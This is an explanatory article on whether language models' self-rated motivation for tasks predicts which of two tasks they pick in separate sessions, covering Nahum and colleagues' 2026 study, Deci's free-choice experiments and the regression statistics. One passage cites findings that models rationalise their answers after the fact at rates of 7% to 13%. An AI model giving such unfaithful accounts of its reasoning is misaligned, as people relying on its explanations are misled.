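# Using task choice to check language models' self-reported motivation

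## Why a model's stated motivation needs a check

A large language model will answer if asked how much it wants to do a task. Researchers have started to collect these answers because a model that could report its own motivation would give them an easy way to predict where it will make an effort and what it will avoid. But the answers may be worthless. One way to check is to offer the model two tasks in a separate conversation, make it pick one, and see whether it picks the task it rated higher.

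In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-v0.3 7B) to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. "Count from 1 to 1 billion" got a low rating, which a model explained by citing the task's "repetitive and time-intensive nature". Planning a vacation itinerary got a high rating, with the explanation that it was "a fun and creative task". Newer systems have superseded all five models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

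Self-reported motivation here means the number a model gives when someone asks how motivated it is to do a task. The term doesn't imply that the model has inner experience. Nahum and colleagues attach the same caution to their measure, and the check works the same way whether or not a model has such experience.

### How the number could be empty

Patterns in the training text could explain both ratings. People have long written about disliking repetitive chores and looking forward to holidays, and a model learns from that writing. A system that had learned only which words tend to follow which would probably still give a low rating to a request to count to a billion and a high one to a request to plan a trip. It would probably also describe the counting as "repetitive".

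The stated reasons don't help much here. "Time-intensive" fits both a person, who would need about 32 years at one number per second, and a model, which would have to write billions of pieces of text. When Nahum and colleagues sorted the explanations by rating, words such as "tedious", "meh" and "chore" clustered at the bottom of the scale and "enjoy", "fun" and "eager" at the top. They take this as a sign that the ratings draw on human-like concepts of effort and value. They may be right, but simply imitating how humans talk would produce the same vocabulary.

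Nahum and colleagues also recruited 162 participants to judge 60 of the tasks. Some rated how motivated a typical human would be, and the rest rated how motivated an AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the first set of judgments and at 0.39 with the second. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The two sets of human judgments had no detectable relation to each other. Participants expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen on volunteering at an animal shelter, and the models gave it a high rating even though they can't physically do it. Nahum and colleagues find the resemblance to people interesting in its own right. It is more of a warning for anyone who wants to use the ratings to predict a model's behaviour, because the models' rating of shelter work seems to repeat what people say about volunteering.

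Training could also make the ratings uninformative in another way. After a model first learns from text, developers train it further to follow instructions and be helpful, and this shapes how it describes itself. The ratings covered the whole scale, with coding tasks towards the top and repetitive ones towards the bottom, so training had not simply taught the same high rating for every task. But it could still have taught stock answers that vary by task, low for whatever the developers want the model to refuse and high for whatever they want it to be good at. Nahum and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the part of the ratings that resembles human motivation comes mainly from text about people, and that the part that matches expectations about AI comes from the later training.

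The consistency of the ratings also doesn't show that a model is reporting its motivation accurately. Each model rated each task twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average, but a model that rates chores by a stereotype will give similar ratings both times. Psychologists call this kind of consistency "reliability" and distinguish it from "validity", which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to.

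Convergent validity would help here. This is agreement between different measures meant to capture the same thing. Suppose someone keeps a diary of how active she was each week and also wears a step counter. If the weeks she describes as active are the weeks with the most steps, the diary gains some credibility. But the two measures have to differ enough for their agreement to be informative. Nahum and colleagues had the models rate each task a second way, first on interest, challenge, mastery, fear and value, and then overall. The overall score correlated at 0.84 with the plain rating. The models were answering much the same kind of question both times, so whatever distorted one rating probably distorted the other, and a stronger check needs a measure that isn't a rating.

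### Asking in one place and choosing in another

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. If a commuter tells a survey that she prefers the train but drives to work every morning, her stated preference is for the train and her revealed preference is for driving.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied the distinction to language models. They might ask a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, and separately have it fill in a pronoun for a nurse who has just walked into a room, with "she" and "he" as the only options. In the models they tested, which have since been superseded, the answer about the general principle often conflicted with the choice in the specific case.

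The pronoun question is already a forced choice, which is the form that a test of motivation needs. In such a test, a forced choice is a prompt that offers two tasks, such as counting to a billion and planning the vacation, and requires the model to pick exactly one. This is useful as a second measure mainly because a model can rate every task highly, but it has to give up one task to choose the other.

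The rating and the choice have to happen in different sessions. A session is a single conversation, and anything the user or the model has already written in it is part of the input for the model's next response. If a model has just rated the counting 15 and the itinerary 90, and then picks the itinerary, the pick may show only that the model can continue a text without contradicting it. Gu and colleagues call for a new chat for every prompt when someone uses the models through their websites, because an earlier answer in the same chat can make later ones agree with it. They present this as a methodological precaution and don't measure the size of the effect. An independent session is therefore a new conversation that contains nothing from any other measurement.

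A model's choice between tasks is also partly random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, and the software draws one. The sampling temperature, usually written T, controls how random that draw is. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the choice depends on one word, and the model gives the itinerary 70% and the counting 30%, those probabilities stay the same at T = 1. They become about 84% and 16% at T = 0.5, and about 60% and 40% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the itinerary's probability approaches 100%. Nahum and colleagues left the temperature at its default setting, so each pick in their data is a single draw, and the model could choose differently if given the same pair of tasks again.

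### What psychologists do with people

Psychologists faced the problem of empty self-reports long before language models existed, and their standard remedy was also to watch what people choose. This method came out of a dispute about rewards in the 1960s, when the dominant school, behaviourism, attributed behaviour to external rewards and punishments. Behaviourism struggled to explain play and exploration, which animals and people take up without any obvious reward. Doing something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable is called intrinsic motivation. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, wanted to know how paying people for an activity affects their intrinsic motivation, so he needed a way to measure it.

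*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how Deci measured intrinsic motivation. He had 24 participants work on Soma puzzles, in which the player assembles blocks into a given three-dimensional figure, over three sessions at least a day apart. In the middle of the first session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. Participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines, or do whatever else they liked, while an observer secretly counted the seconds each of them spent on the puzzles. This count is a measure of intrinsic motivation because the participants were alone, believed nobody was watching, had other things to do, and got nothing for continuing.

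In the second session, Deci paid half of the participants a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them the money had run out and repeated the free period. The paid participants then spent much less time on the puzzles than they had at the start, while the unpaid participants showed a smaller drop. With 24 people, the result was only marginally significant. Ryan and colleagues, who work in the tradition Deci founded, think the paper would very likely not get published today, and they credit its influence to the new method and the theory around it. They also doubt that a break in the middle of an experiment is really free, since participants may still think they need to perform. In his 1972 experiments, Deci moved the free period to the end of a single session and compared randomly assigned groups.

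Many studies then used the method. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies and found that rewards for engaging in an activity lowered free-choice motivation by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for performing well by 0.28. Eisenberger and Cameron had argued in 1996 that the effect was a myth. According to Ryan and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 1999 review, the review traced that conclusion to wrong values and misclassified studies. Despite this dispute, time on task in a free period became a standard measure of intrinsic motivation.

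Psychologists still ask people about their motivation, however. The usual questionnaire is the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), a set of up to 45 statements that participants rate from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). Only one of its seven subscales, interest/enjoyment, counts as the self-report of intrinsic motivation, with statements such as "This activity was fun to do". The accompanying notes acknowledge that the purpose of the items is obvious, so a participant who wants to look good, or who resents the experimenter, can answer accordingly. The notes also recommend using several statements rather than one, because subscales with multiple items consistently do better than single items. A request for one number from 0 to 100 has both weaknesses, since its purpose is obvious and it is a single item.

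Behaviour can also mislead, so researchers want both measures. The *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* notes cite a 1991 study by Ryan, Koestner and Deci of people who were ego-involved, meaning that they took the task as a test of their own ability or worth. When feedback had not confirmed that they were doing well, these participants kept at the activity in the free period for longer than people who were simply absorbed in the task. By Deci's measure they were more motivated, but they did not report matching interest and enjoyment, and their time on the activity did not correlate with their self-reports. They seem to have been working under pressure, perhaps to prove something, which can't be distinguished from enjoyment by timing alone. According to the notes, researchers can be confident that they have measured intrinsic motivation only if free-choice behaviour and self-reported interest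 are significantly correlated.

Even when things go well, the correlations between self-reports of effort or interest and the matching behaviour are "quite modest", according to the same notes. They are often around 0.4, so one measure accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. This is a rule of thumb from researchers who use the scale and carries less weight than a pooled estimate from a meta-analysis, but it suggests that a self-report can be useful and still leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

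Some of this transfers badly to language models. A model can't be left alone for eight minutes to do as it likes, because it writes only when prompted. The forced choice keeps mainly one of Deci's conditions, the alternative activity, and it records a single pick instead of a count of seconds. The 0.4 correlation is also a poor benchmark. In experiments like Deci's, the correlation is typically calculated across many people who all did the same activity, whereas with a model it is calculated across many tasks for a single respondent, so there is no reason to expect the two figures to match.

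The strict requirement does transfer, and it gives the ratings a test they could fail. If the ratings reflect something that also guides what the model does, they should predict its choices in separate sessions where no rating has appeared. The model should tend to choose the itinerary over the counting, and it should choose the higher-rated of two tasks more often when their ratings are further apart. Passing the test would not establish why the ratings predict the choices, since a model that has merely absorbed how people talk about chores might also have absorbed which ones they avoid.

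## The experiment: separate ratings, then a choice between two tasks

Nahum and colleagues ran this test on their five models. Each model rated every task individually and also chose between tasks in pairs. The ratings and choices took place in separate sessions, so it makes no difference which came first.

### The tasks and the models

The dataset consists of 264 general tasks, which Nahum and colleagues broke down into 1,305 specific sub-tasks. For example, "Generating a Story" became separate requests for a two-chapter drama about a knight and a princess and a mystery about a missing painting. The models rated and chose between the sub-tasks, so "task" from here on means one of these sub-tasks. Nahum and colleagues took the tasks from their own ideas, brainstorming with a language model, and existing collections of instructions.

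The experiment uses a new dataset built for it, because existing collections contain few repetitive tasks and few that a model can't or shouldn't do. A test of motivation needs tasks like these, which a model might rate low. Models have also probably seen the existing collections during training, which could distort their ratings. The new dataset is now public, so later models may have seen it too.

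The tasks fall into 15 categories, and a task can belong to more than one. Brainstorming is the largest category, with 204 tasks, and creative writing has 165. Another 83 tasks are repetitive or exhaustive, 169 involve physical actions, and 70 are tasks that a model ought to refuse on ethical or legal grounds. If the last two categories don't overlap, they make up 18% of the dataset, and about a third of randomly drawn pairs will contain at least one task that the model can't or shouldn't do. A choice in one of those pairs may reflect ability or permission more than motivation.

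All five models were "instruct" versions, trained by their developers to follow instructions rather than just continue a text. Unlike many newer models, they don't work through a problem in a separate stretch of reasoning before responding. Nahum and colleagues ran Llama and Mistral on their own machines and the other three through Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. They left the temperature at each provider's default, so the five models may have run with different amounts of randomness.

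### The two prompts

In each rating session, Nahum and colleagues gave the model one task and asked how motivated it was to do it. The model had to respond in JSON, a machine-readable format, with a short explanation first and then a number from 1 ("not motivated at all") to 100 ("extremely motivated"). The prompt's scale starts at 1, although the researchers later sort the ratings into bands that start at 0. Each model rated each task twice, for about 13,000 ratings in total, and the researchers averaged the two numbers.

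The choice sessions used 1,500 randomly drawn pairs of tasks, the same for every model. The model received the two tasks as Task 1 and Task 2, with the instruction "Choose one task and do it." Its response again had to start with JSON, with the number of the chosen task in the first field and a one-sentence reason for choosing it over the other in the second. The model then had to write "ANSWER:" on a new line and do the task. Each model received each pair twice, with the tasks in the same order both times, so position bias could affect both choices.

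The 1,305 tasks form about 851,000 possible pairs, and the experiment covered about 0.2% of them. The researchers chose the pairs at random, so they could not favour pairs where they already expected the ratings and choices to agree. But most random pairs combine very different tasks, such as a Python program and a physical errand, so relatively few test whether the ratings can distinguish between two similar tasks.

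The choice prompt doesn't mention motivation, preference or enjoyment. By contrast, in one of their experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) showed models two questions and asked which they would prefer to answer. A model could treat that as another request to describe itself. Nahum and colleagues' wording avoids this, which makes the choice more useful as a second measure. But their prompt gives no grounds for choosing, so a model could pick the task that is easier or more useful to someone, or the only one of the two it can do in writing.

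The prompt also has no option to do neither task. A model that rated both tasks at 5 still has to pick one, so its choice shows only which of the two it prefers. *Social Priors* (2026) adds a way to opt out and treats it as the zero point on a scale of preference, so a task falls below zero if the model would rather do nothing. With an option like that, Nahum and colleagues could have tested whether models avoid tasks they rate at 5 or are just less drawn to them than to tasks they rate at 50.

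### Reason first or number first

In the rating prompt, the reason comes before the number, and in the choice prompt it comes after. The order matters because whatever a model has already written becomes part of its input. When a model rates the task of counting to a billion, it first writes that the task is repetitive, then gives a number based on that. When it chooses between two tasks, it has to write 1 or 2 first, so its explanation can't affect the choice.

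Whether a model gives its reasons before or after its score can change the score a lot. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a version of GPT-4 scored 25 sets of flawed dialogues. Its mean score was 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, even though the reasons were similar. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), models did better on 85% of the evaluation metrics when they analysed a dialogue before rating it. When they rated first, the score sometimes didn't match the reasons that followed. Both experiments were about judging dialogues, so the effect may not be the same size for ratings of motivation.

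The ratings may therefore depend partly on which explanation the model happened to write. A model that starts with "fun and creative" will probably go on to give a high number. The model makes its choice without first writing an explanation, so there is no obvious reason that a rating based only on the explanation would predict the choice. This makes agreement between the two measures a little more informative than if both prompts had asked for a reason first.

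The model's explanations of its choices are weak evidence of why it made them. A model that must state its conclusion first commits to an answer before it has generated the reasoning that would inform it (*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, 2026). The same paper cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models in commercial use rationalised their answers after the fact at rates of 7% to 13%. "I chose the itinerary because it is more creative" could be such a rationalisation.

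The difference between the prompts would be smaller with newer models. Nine of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested always reason before they respond, so they can compare the two tasks at length before writing their choice.

### How stable the ratings are

The first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.88, so they didn't change at random from one session to the next. If they had, they couldn't have predicted anything. The average of two ratings is steadier than either one alone. Psychologists estimate the reliability of such an average with the Spearman–Brown formula, which here gives 2 × 0.88 / (1 + 0.88), or about 0.94.

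However, two sets of ratings can correlate highly just because the tasks differ widely. Suppose a model rates tasks it can't or shouldn't do at around 10 and all other tasks at around 85, and its ratings within each group vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. If 18% of the tasks are in the low group, the model's two sets of ratings will correlate at about 0.89, but they won't show whether it is more motivated to write a poem or to debug a program.

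The distance between two ratings of the same task therefore matters. For the imaginary model, it would average about 11 points. Nahum and colleagues report a mean absolute deviation of about 5 points on average, so their models were mostly steadier than that, except for Llama at 15.9 points. If the average of 5 includes Llama, the other four models deviated by about 2 points on average.

Llama's ratings are therefore a poor guide when two tasks have similar ratings. It could rate one task at 70 and another at 80, then reverse them the next time. Close pairs are also likely to be common, because many ratings fall in the upper part of the scale. The models' mean ratings ranged from 68 for Llama to 82 for GPT-4o.

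The ratings also need to be consistent across wordings. The overall score from the version with five preliminary ratings correlated at 0.84 with the plain rating, each averaged over two responses. If the two versions were equally reliable and the wording made no difference, the correlation should have been about 0.94. So the wording seems to have changed some of the ratings, but few of them by much.

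That longer version also gives some idea of what the models treat as motivation. Their overall score correlated at 0.93 with interest, 0.78 with mastery (which the prompt defined as confidence in being able to complete the task), and −0.74 with fear of doing the task poorly. These correlations are probably inflated, because a model wrote all six numbers in one response and had the first five in its input when it wrote the overall score. Even so, a model's stated motivation seems to depend partly on how well it expects to do.

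Ratings that the models gave after doing a task agreed less well with the original ratings. When a model did a task and then rated, in the same conversation, how motivated it had been, its rating correlated with the original at 0.64. When it was asked how motivated it would be to do a similar task, the correlation was 0.71. These lower correlations don't necessarily count against the original ratings, since people also change their minds about a task after doing it. The rating from before the work is the relevant one for the choice test, because a model choosing between two tasks hasn't done either yet.

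### What separate sessions rule out

A choice session included no earlier rating for the model to match and no indication that its choice would be compared with one.

It is hard to keep ratings and choices separate with people. Someone who rates 20 activities and then chooses among them an hour later will remember some of her ratings, and may want her choices to match them. Researchers could wait a few weeks for her to forget, but by then her tastes may have changed. A model avoids both problems because it carries nothing over between sessions unless the software adds it, and its weights, the numbers from training that determine how it responds, stay the same.

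But the same weights produce both the rating and the choice, from the same description of the task. Suppose a teacher grades an essay, forgets the grade, and grades the essay again months later. If the two grades match, she can't have copied the first, but she could have marked the essay down for messy handwriting both times. Similarly, the words "1 billion" could make a model's response more negative in any context, which would lower its rating of the counting task and also make it less likely to choose that task.

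Using separate sessions doesn't show whether a model is responding to the task itself or to particular words in its description. Researchers could partly address this by having the model rate one description of each task in one session and choose between paraphrases in the other. If the ratings still predicted the choices, at least the exact wording would not be the reason. Nahum and colleagues used the same descriptions throughout.

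### Whether the models did the task they chose

Nahum and colleagues write in their results section that the models had to carry out the task they chose. The prompt did tell the models to do this, but according to the methods section, the researchers stopped each response at "ANSWER:", before the model had done any of the work, and recorded only which task it picked.

Stopping the response before the model began the task did not influence its choice of 1 or 2. A researcher can set the software that runs a model to end the response as soon as certain text appears. This setting isn't part of the model's input, so it doesn't change the probability of anything the model writes before that point.

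Wang and colleagues make this argument about one of their own experiments. They had models choose between two professional assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks, and start on the one they picked. To save money, they cut the response off after 300 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one). They point out that the models didn't know about the limit when they chose. The models in the study by Nahum and colleagues didn't know either, and had no reason to expect that their responses would end early.

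Economists often give participants in an experiment what they choose, so that a participant who misstates her preference ends up with the worse option. Wang and colleagues see the task itself as the equivalent stake for a model, which is why it matters what the model could expect to follow from its choice. They claim that the choices have real consequences for the models "and they know this". This claim is hard to assess, since nobody has established that a dull task makes a model worse off.

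It is easier to test whether the work ahead affects the choice, and Wang and colleagues have some evidence that it does. In another experiment, they had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 words or 20, and then complete the version they chose. When the amount of text to write was the same, models usually chose the shorter version more often if the task was tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures) than if it was creative (writing metaphors or crossword clues). We would not expect this difference if the work ahead had no effect on the choice. However, the difference tended to be larger in more capable models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, was the least capable of the 20 that Wang and colleagues tested. The models that Nahum and colleagues tested may therefore have responded less to the work ahead than newer ones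 do.

Stopping the model before it starts the task limits what its choice can show. Deci timed how long people actually spent on the puzzles, whereas Nahum and colleagues recorded only which task the model said it would do. The choice and the rating are both numbers in a JSON field, but the choice is more than a second self-report because the model wrote it under an instruction to go straight on to the task. Even so, the data can't show whether a model that picked the itinerary would have written a detailed plan, written two careless lines, or refused.

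Other researchers have left a similar gap. *Social Priors* takes its prompt from the study by Wang and colleagues and describes the choices as revealed preferences because the model has to perform the task it picks. But it measures those choices from the probabilities of the letters A and B at the very start of the response, which a researcher can read before the model has started the task.

Nahum and colleagues say they used the stop to avoid unnecessary text. They studied the models' work in other sessions, where each model did a single assigned task. Those answers averaged about 540 tokens, with a cap of 1,000. At that length, letting the models finish would have added roughly 8 million tokens for the 15,000 choices made without a promised reward or other framing. This seems affordable, given that Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on their entire study, in which 20 models completed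 the chosen work in two of the three experiments. Nahum and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could remove the stop and see what the models do with the tasks they pick.

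## Testing whether ratings predict choices

For each of the 1,500 pairs, the experiment provides the model's ratings of both tasks and its choice between them. Nahum and colleagues tested in two ways whether the ratings predict the choices. They fitted a curve that converts the difference between two ratings into a probability of choosing one of the tasks, and they calculated how much higher the model had rated the tasks it picked than the ones it passed over. By both tests, the ratings of all five models predicted their choices. But another figure in the same table seems to contradict this for GPT-4o Mini, which picked its higher-rated task only 49.2% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

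### From a rating difference to a probability

A is the first task in the prompt, and B is the second. The rating difference, D, is the self-reported motivation for A minus that for B. If a model rated the vacation itinerary 90 and the counting 15, D is 75 when the itinerary comes first and −75 when the counting comes first.

The simplest model would add a fixed amount to the probability of choosing A for every extra point of D. But a straight line eventually goes above 100% or below 0%. Statisticians get around this by using odds, the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. If p is the probability of choosing A, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 75% to odds of 3, and 90% to odds of 9. Odds can't fall below 0, but their natural logarithm can take any value, so a straight line can describe it:

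ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·D

Undoing the logarithm gives p/(1 − p) = exp(a + b·D), and solving for p gives the logistic model:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·D)))

As D rises, this probability follows an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%.

The constant a sets the probability that the model picks the first task when it rates both tasks equally. If a is 0, the model is equally likely to pick either task. If a is positive, the model favours the first task, which is one form of position bias.

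The slope b measures how strongly the choices follow the ratings. If b is 0, the ratings don't help predict the choices. Each extra point of D multiplies the odds of choosing A by exp(b), called the odds ratio, so ten extra points multiply them by exp(10b).

The same formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used it in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* to place political texts on a scale, for example by how negative a campaign advertisement was about the opposing candidate. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a strength, z, and the probability that item i beats item j is exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(zᵢ) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(zᵢ − zⱼ))). If each task's strength is b times its rating, this is the logistic model with a = 0.

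Researchers normally estimate the strengths from the choices themselves, as Wang and colleagues did for their questions and assignments. This makes the model very flexible, because it has one adjustable number for every item. Nahum and colleagues' regression is a harder test because the ratings come from other sessions and it can adjust only b, and perhaps a.

The sampling temperature also affects b, because it divides the log odds. At T = 0.5, the log odds for every pair would be twice as large as at T = 1, so the slope would be steeper even with the same underlying preferences. Some of the differences between the five models' slopes could therefore come from their providers' default temperatures.

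### The results for the five models

The table shows the results for choices without a promised reward or other framing. The third and fourth columns follow from b when a = 0.

| Model | Slope b | Odds multiplier for 10 points | Chance of picking the higher-rated task at 10 points | Wald z | Motivation gap | T | Share of choices for the higher-rated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.111 | 3.0 | 75% | 13.73 | 14.0 | 20.12 | 66.1% |
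| GPT-4o Mini | 0.127 | 3.6 | 78% | 9.21 | 8.2 | 13.73 | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.020 | 1.2 | 55% | 6.26 | 10.2 | 6.81 | 59.9% |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 0.034 | 1.4 | 58% | 10.37 | 11.1 | 9.48 | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.042 | 1.5 | 60% | 13.85 | 15.9 | 18.81 | 63.2% |

All five slopes are positive, but ratings predict choices much better for some models than for others. If GPT-4o rated one task 10 points above another, the fitted curve gives a 75% chance that it picks the higher-rated task. For Llama, the same difference gives a 55% chance, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and it would take a difference of about 55 points to reach 75%.

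The Wald z shows how clearly the data distinguish a slope from zero. It is the slope divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the slope would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new data. GPT-4o's standard error is 0.111/13.73, or about 0.008. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.095 to 0.127, so ten extra points multiply the odds by between 2.6 and 3.6. If the ratings were unrelated to the choices, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only about 5% of experiments. The smallest z in the table is 6.26, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of the slopes, provided the standard errors are right.

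A high z doesn't mean that the choices follow the ratings closely. Gemini has the highest z even though its slope is only a third of GPT-4o Mini's, because its standard error is much smaller. With enough pairs, even a slope too shallow to be useful would have a high z.

### How far apart the picked and rejected tasks were

The second test uses rating differences instead of the curve. For each choice, Nahum and colleagues subtracted the rating of the unchosen task from the rating of the chosen one. The average difference, called the motivation gap, ranged from 8.2 points for GPT-4o Mini to 15.9 for Gemini.

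They then used a one-sample t-test to check whether the gap could be an accident. The test statistic is

T = gap / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of them. If the ratings had no relation to the choices, the differences would average out to about zero and T would rarely go beyond 2 in either direction. The actual values run from 6.8 to 20.1.

Like z, t grows with the amount of data. Dividing it by √n removes this dependence and gives the gap in standard deviations, a common measure of effect size. As a rule of thumb, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Nahum and colleagues don't report n for these tests, but if they used one difference for each of the 1,500 pairs, the effect sizes would be 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for Gemini, 0.35 for GPT-4o Mini, 0.24 for Mistral and 0.18 for Llama.

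The real n was probably smaller than 1,500, at least for Llama. With 1,500 differences, a gap of 10.2 and a T of 6.81 imply a standard deviation of 58 points, and Llama's differences could only vary that much if most of its ratings were near one end of the scale or the other. The test may have included only the pairs where a model picked the same task both times. Nahum and colleagues report a gap of 12 points for those pairs in the text, which is close to the table's average of 11.9. A smaller n would make the effect sizes larger. With 750 differences, for example, they would range from 0.25 to 0.73.

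An average gap can also hide a lot of variation between pairs. Suppose that in a tenth of its pairs, a model rates the two tasks 82 points apart and always picks the higher-rated one. In the other pairs, its ratings are only about a point apart and it picks at random. Its average gap would be about 8.2 points, the same as GPT-4o Mini's, even though its ratings didn't predict its choices in nine pairs out of ten. This could easily happen in this dataset, where about a third of the pairs probably contain a task that a model can't or shouldn't do.

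### Why the higher-rated task won so rarely

On average, the models picked the higher-rated task in 57.6% of cases, which seems low given the slopes and gaps. GPT-4o Mini and Mistral were both just below 50%. GPT-4o Mini is the strangest case because its slope, the steepest of all, suggests that its choices follow its ratings more closely than any other model's, while its percentage suggests that they don't follow them at all.

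Small differences between ratings can't fully explain this. Even the imaginary model that picks at random in nine pairs out of ten would pick the higher-rated task 55% of the time, because it always picks that task in the remaining tenth. If the rating differences followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.35 would mean GPT-4o Mini picked the higher-rated task about 64% of the time. Rating differences don't follow a bell curve, so 64% is a rough guide, but 49.2% is far below it.

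Tied ratings are the most likely cause. If a model gave both tasks the same rating, either choice may count as a failure to pick the higher-rated task. Suppose a model rates half of its tasks 85, a quarter 90, 15% 80, and 10% 20. Its mean rating would be 79, close to GPT-4o Mini's 81, and the chance that two random tasks have the same rating would be 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.1², or about 35%. If GPT-4o Mini had that many ties and they counted as failures, a share of 49.2% would mean that it picked the higher-rated task in about 75% of the other pairs.

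Language models tend to reuse a few numbers. Licht and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, asked to score campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. They call this heaping and consider it especially likely on fine-grained scales such as 0 to 100, where models often give multiples of 5 or 10. The training text may contribute. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared to about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) also found that models' scores cluster on whole numbers and on the midpoint of the scale. Averaging two ratings, as Nahum and colleagues did, breaks some ties, but two tasks still tie if the model rates both of them 85 each time.

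A narrow range of ratings makes the problem worse. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) points out that when a model scoring research articles uses only part of the scale, two articles must differ a lot before their scores differ at all. For example, if a model's motivation varied from 1 to 100 but it only gave ratings in multiples of 5 between 70 and 95, it could give the same rating to two tasks whose motivation levels were almost 20 points apart.

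Ties would also explain how GPT-4o Mini can have both the steepest slope and the lowest share. When D and a are both 0, the logistic model predicts 50% for any b, so only pairs with different ratings affect the slope. GPT-4o Mini may have followed its ratings closely in those pairs. Having fewer of them would also increase the standard error, which fits with GPT-4o Mini having a lower z than Mistral despite a slope almost four times as steep.

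This explanation isn't certain, because Nahum and colleagues don't define their column "% Chosen Higher". The percentage might instead count a pair as a failure if the model picked each task once. GPT-4o Mini's share rose to 79.2% when a promised reward on one of the tasks raised that task's rating. The first explanation predicts this rise if the reward broke many ties between ratings. The second predicts a rise too, because the reward also made the model's choices more one-sided. Anyone with the published data could settle this by counting separately how often each model picked the higher-rated task, the lower-rated task, or one of two tasks with equal ratings.

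Future experiments could avoid most ties by averaging all the scores a model might give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of recording only the one it writes. Suppose a model gives one task an 85 with 60% probability, a 90 with 30% and an 80 with 10%, and gives another task the same scores with the probabilities of 90 and 80 swapped. The most likely rating is 85 for both, but the weighted averages are 86 and 84. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged pairs of responses, either directly or through weighted scores from 1 to 5, and only 0.15% of the judgments were ties.

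Licht and colleagues found that weighting also made scores more accurate. Without weighting, models did better comparing two texts than scoring each separately, but weighted scores were better than either. If the same holds for motivation, some mismatches between ratings and choices may come from crude ratings, and the choices may be the more accurate measure.

However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it is harder to use on a 100-point scale because some models write a two-digit number in two steps. It also changes scores little when a model puts almost all its probability on one number. Licht and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores remained more bunched together after weighting than those of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

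### What makes a slope steep or shallow

A slope measures the change in log odds per point, so it depends on how a model uses the scale. Two models could make identical choices while one rates tasks between 70 and 90 and the other stretches those ratings evenly across 10 to 90. The second model's rating differences would be four times as large, so its slope would be a quarter as steep, although its ratings would predict its choices equally well. Comparing raw slopes across models can therefore mislead, and their average, 0.066, means little.

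The remedy is to multiply each slope by the standard deviation of that model's rating differences. This standardised slope is the change in log odds when the difference grows by one standard deviation. The gap tests give a rough idea of these standard deviations, because dividing the gap by T gives s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. If every test used the same number of pairs, Mistral's differences were about twice as spread out as GPT-4o Mini's, and Llama's were 2.5 times as spread out.

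GPT-4o Mini's raw slope is more than six times as steep as Llama's, but after standardising, the steepest slope is only about 2.6 times as steep as the shallowest, which is still Llama's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini have almost equal standardised slopes, and the other three models' slopes are about 40% to 50% as steep. Most of the apparent difference between GPT-4o Mini and Llama therefore seems to come from how they use the scale.

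Noise in the ratings also flattens the slope. Any random part of the difference between two ratings doesn't help predict which task the model will pick, so the regression underestimates the effect of each rating point. The observed slope is approximately the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the ratings. The average of two ratings has an estimated reliability of about 0.94 across the five models, which would make the slope only about 6% too shallow.

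Llama's ratings are noisier. Its two ratings of the same task differed by 15.9 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average of two such ratings has a standard error of about 10 points. But this noise explains only a little of why Llama's slope is so shallow. If its averaged ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, their reliability is 1 − 10²/25², or 0.84, and correcting for this would raise the slope from 0.020 to about 0.024. GPT-4o's slope would still be more than four times as steep.

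The constant a can matter too, and Nahum and colleagues don't say whether they included one. They used the Logit function from statsmodels, a Python statistics library, which leaves out the constant unless the user adds it. If they didn't add it, they assumed that a model that rates two tasks equally picks each one half the time, which would be wrong for a model with a position bias. Wang and colleagues included a constant for position and found that it was large in several of their models.

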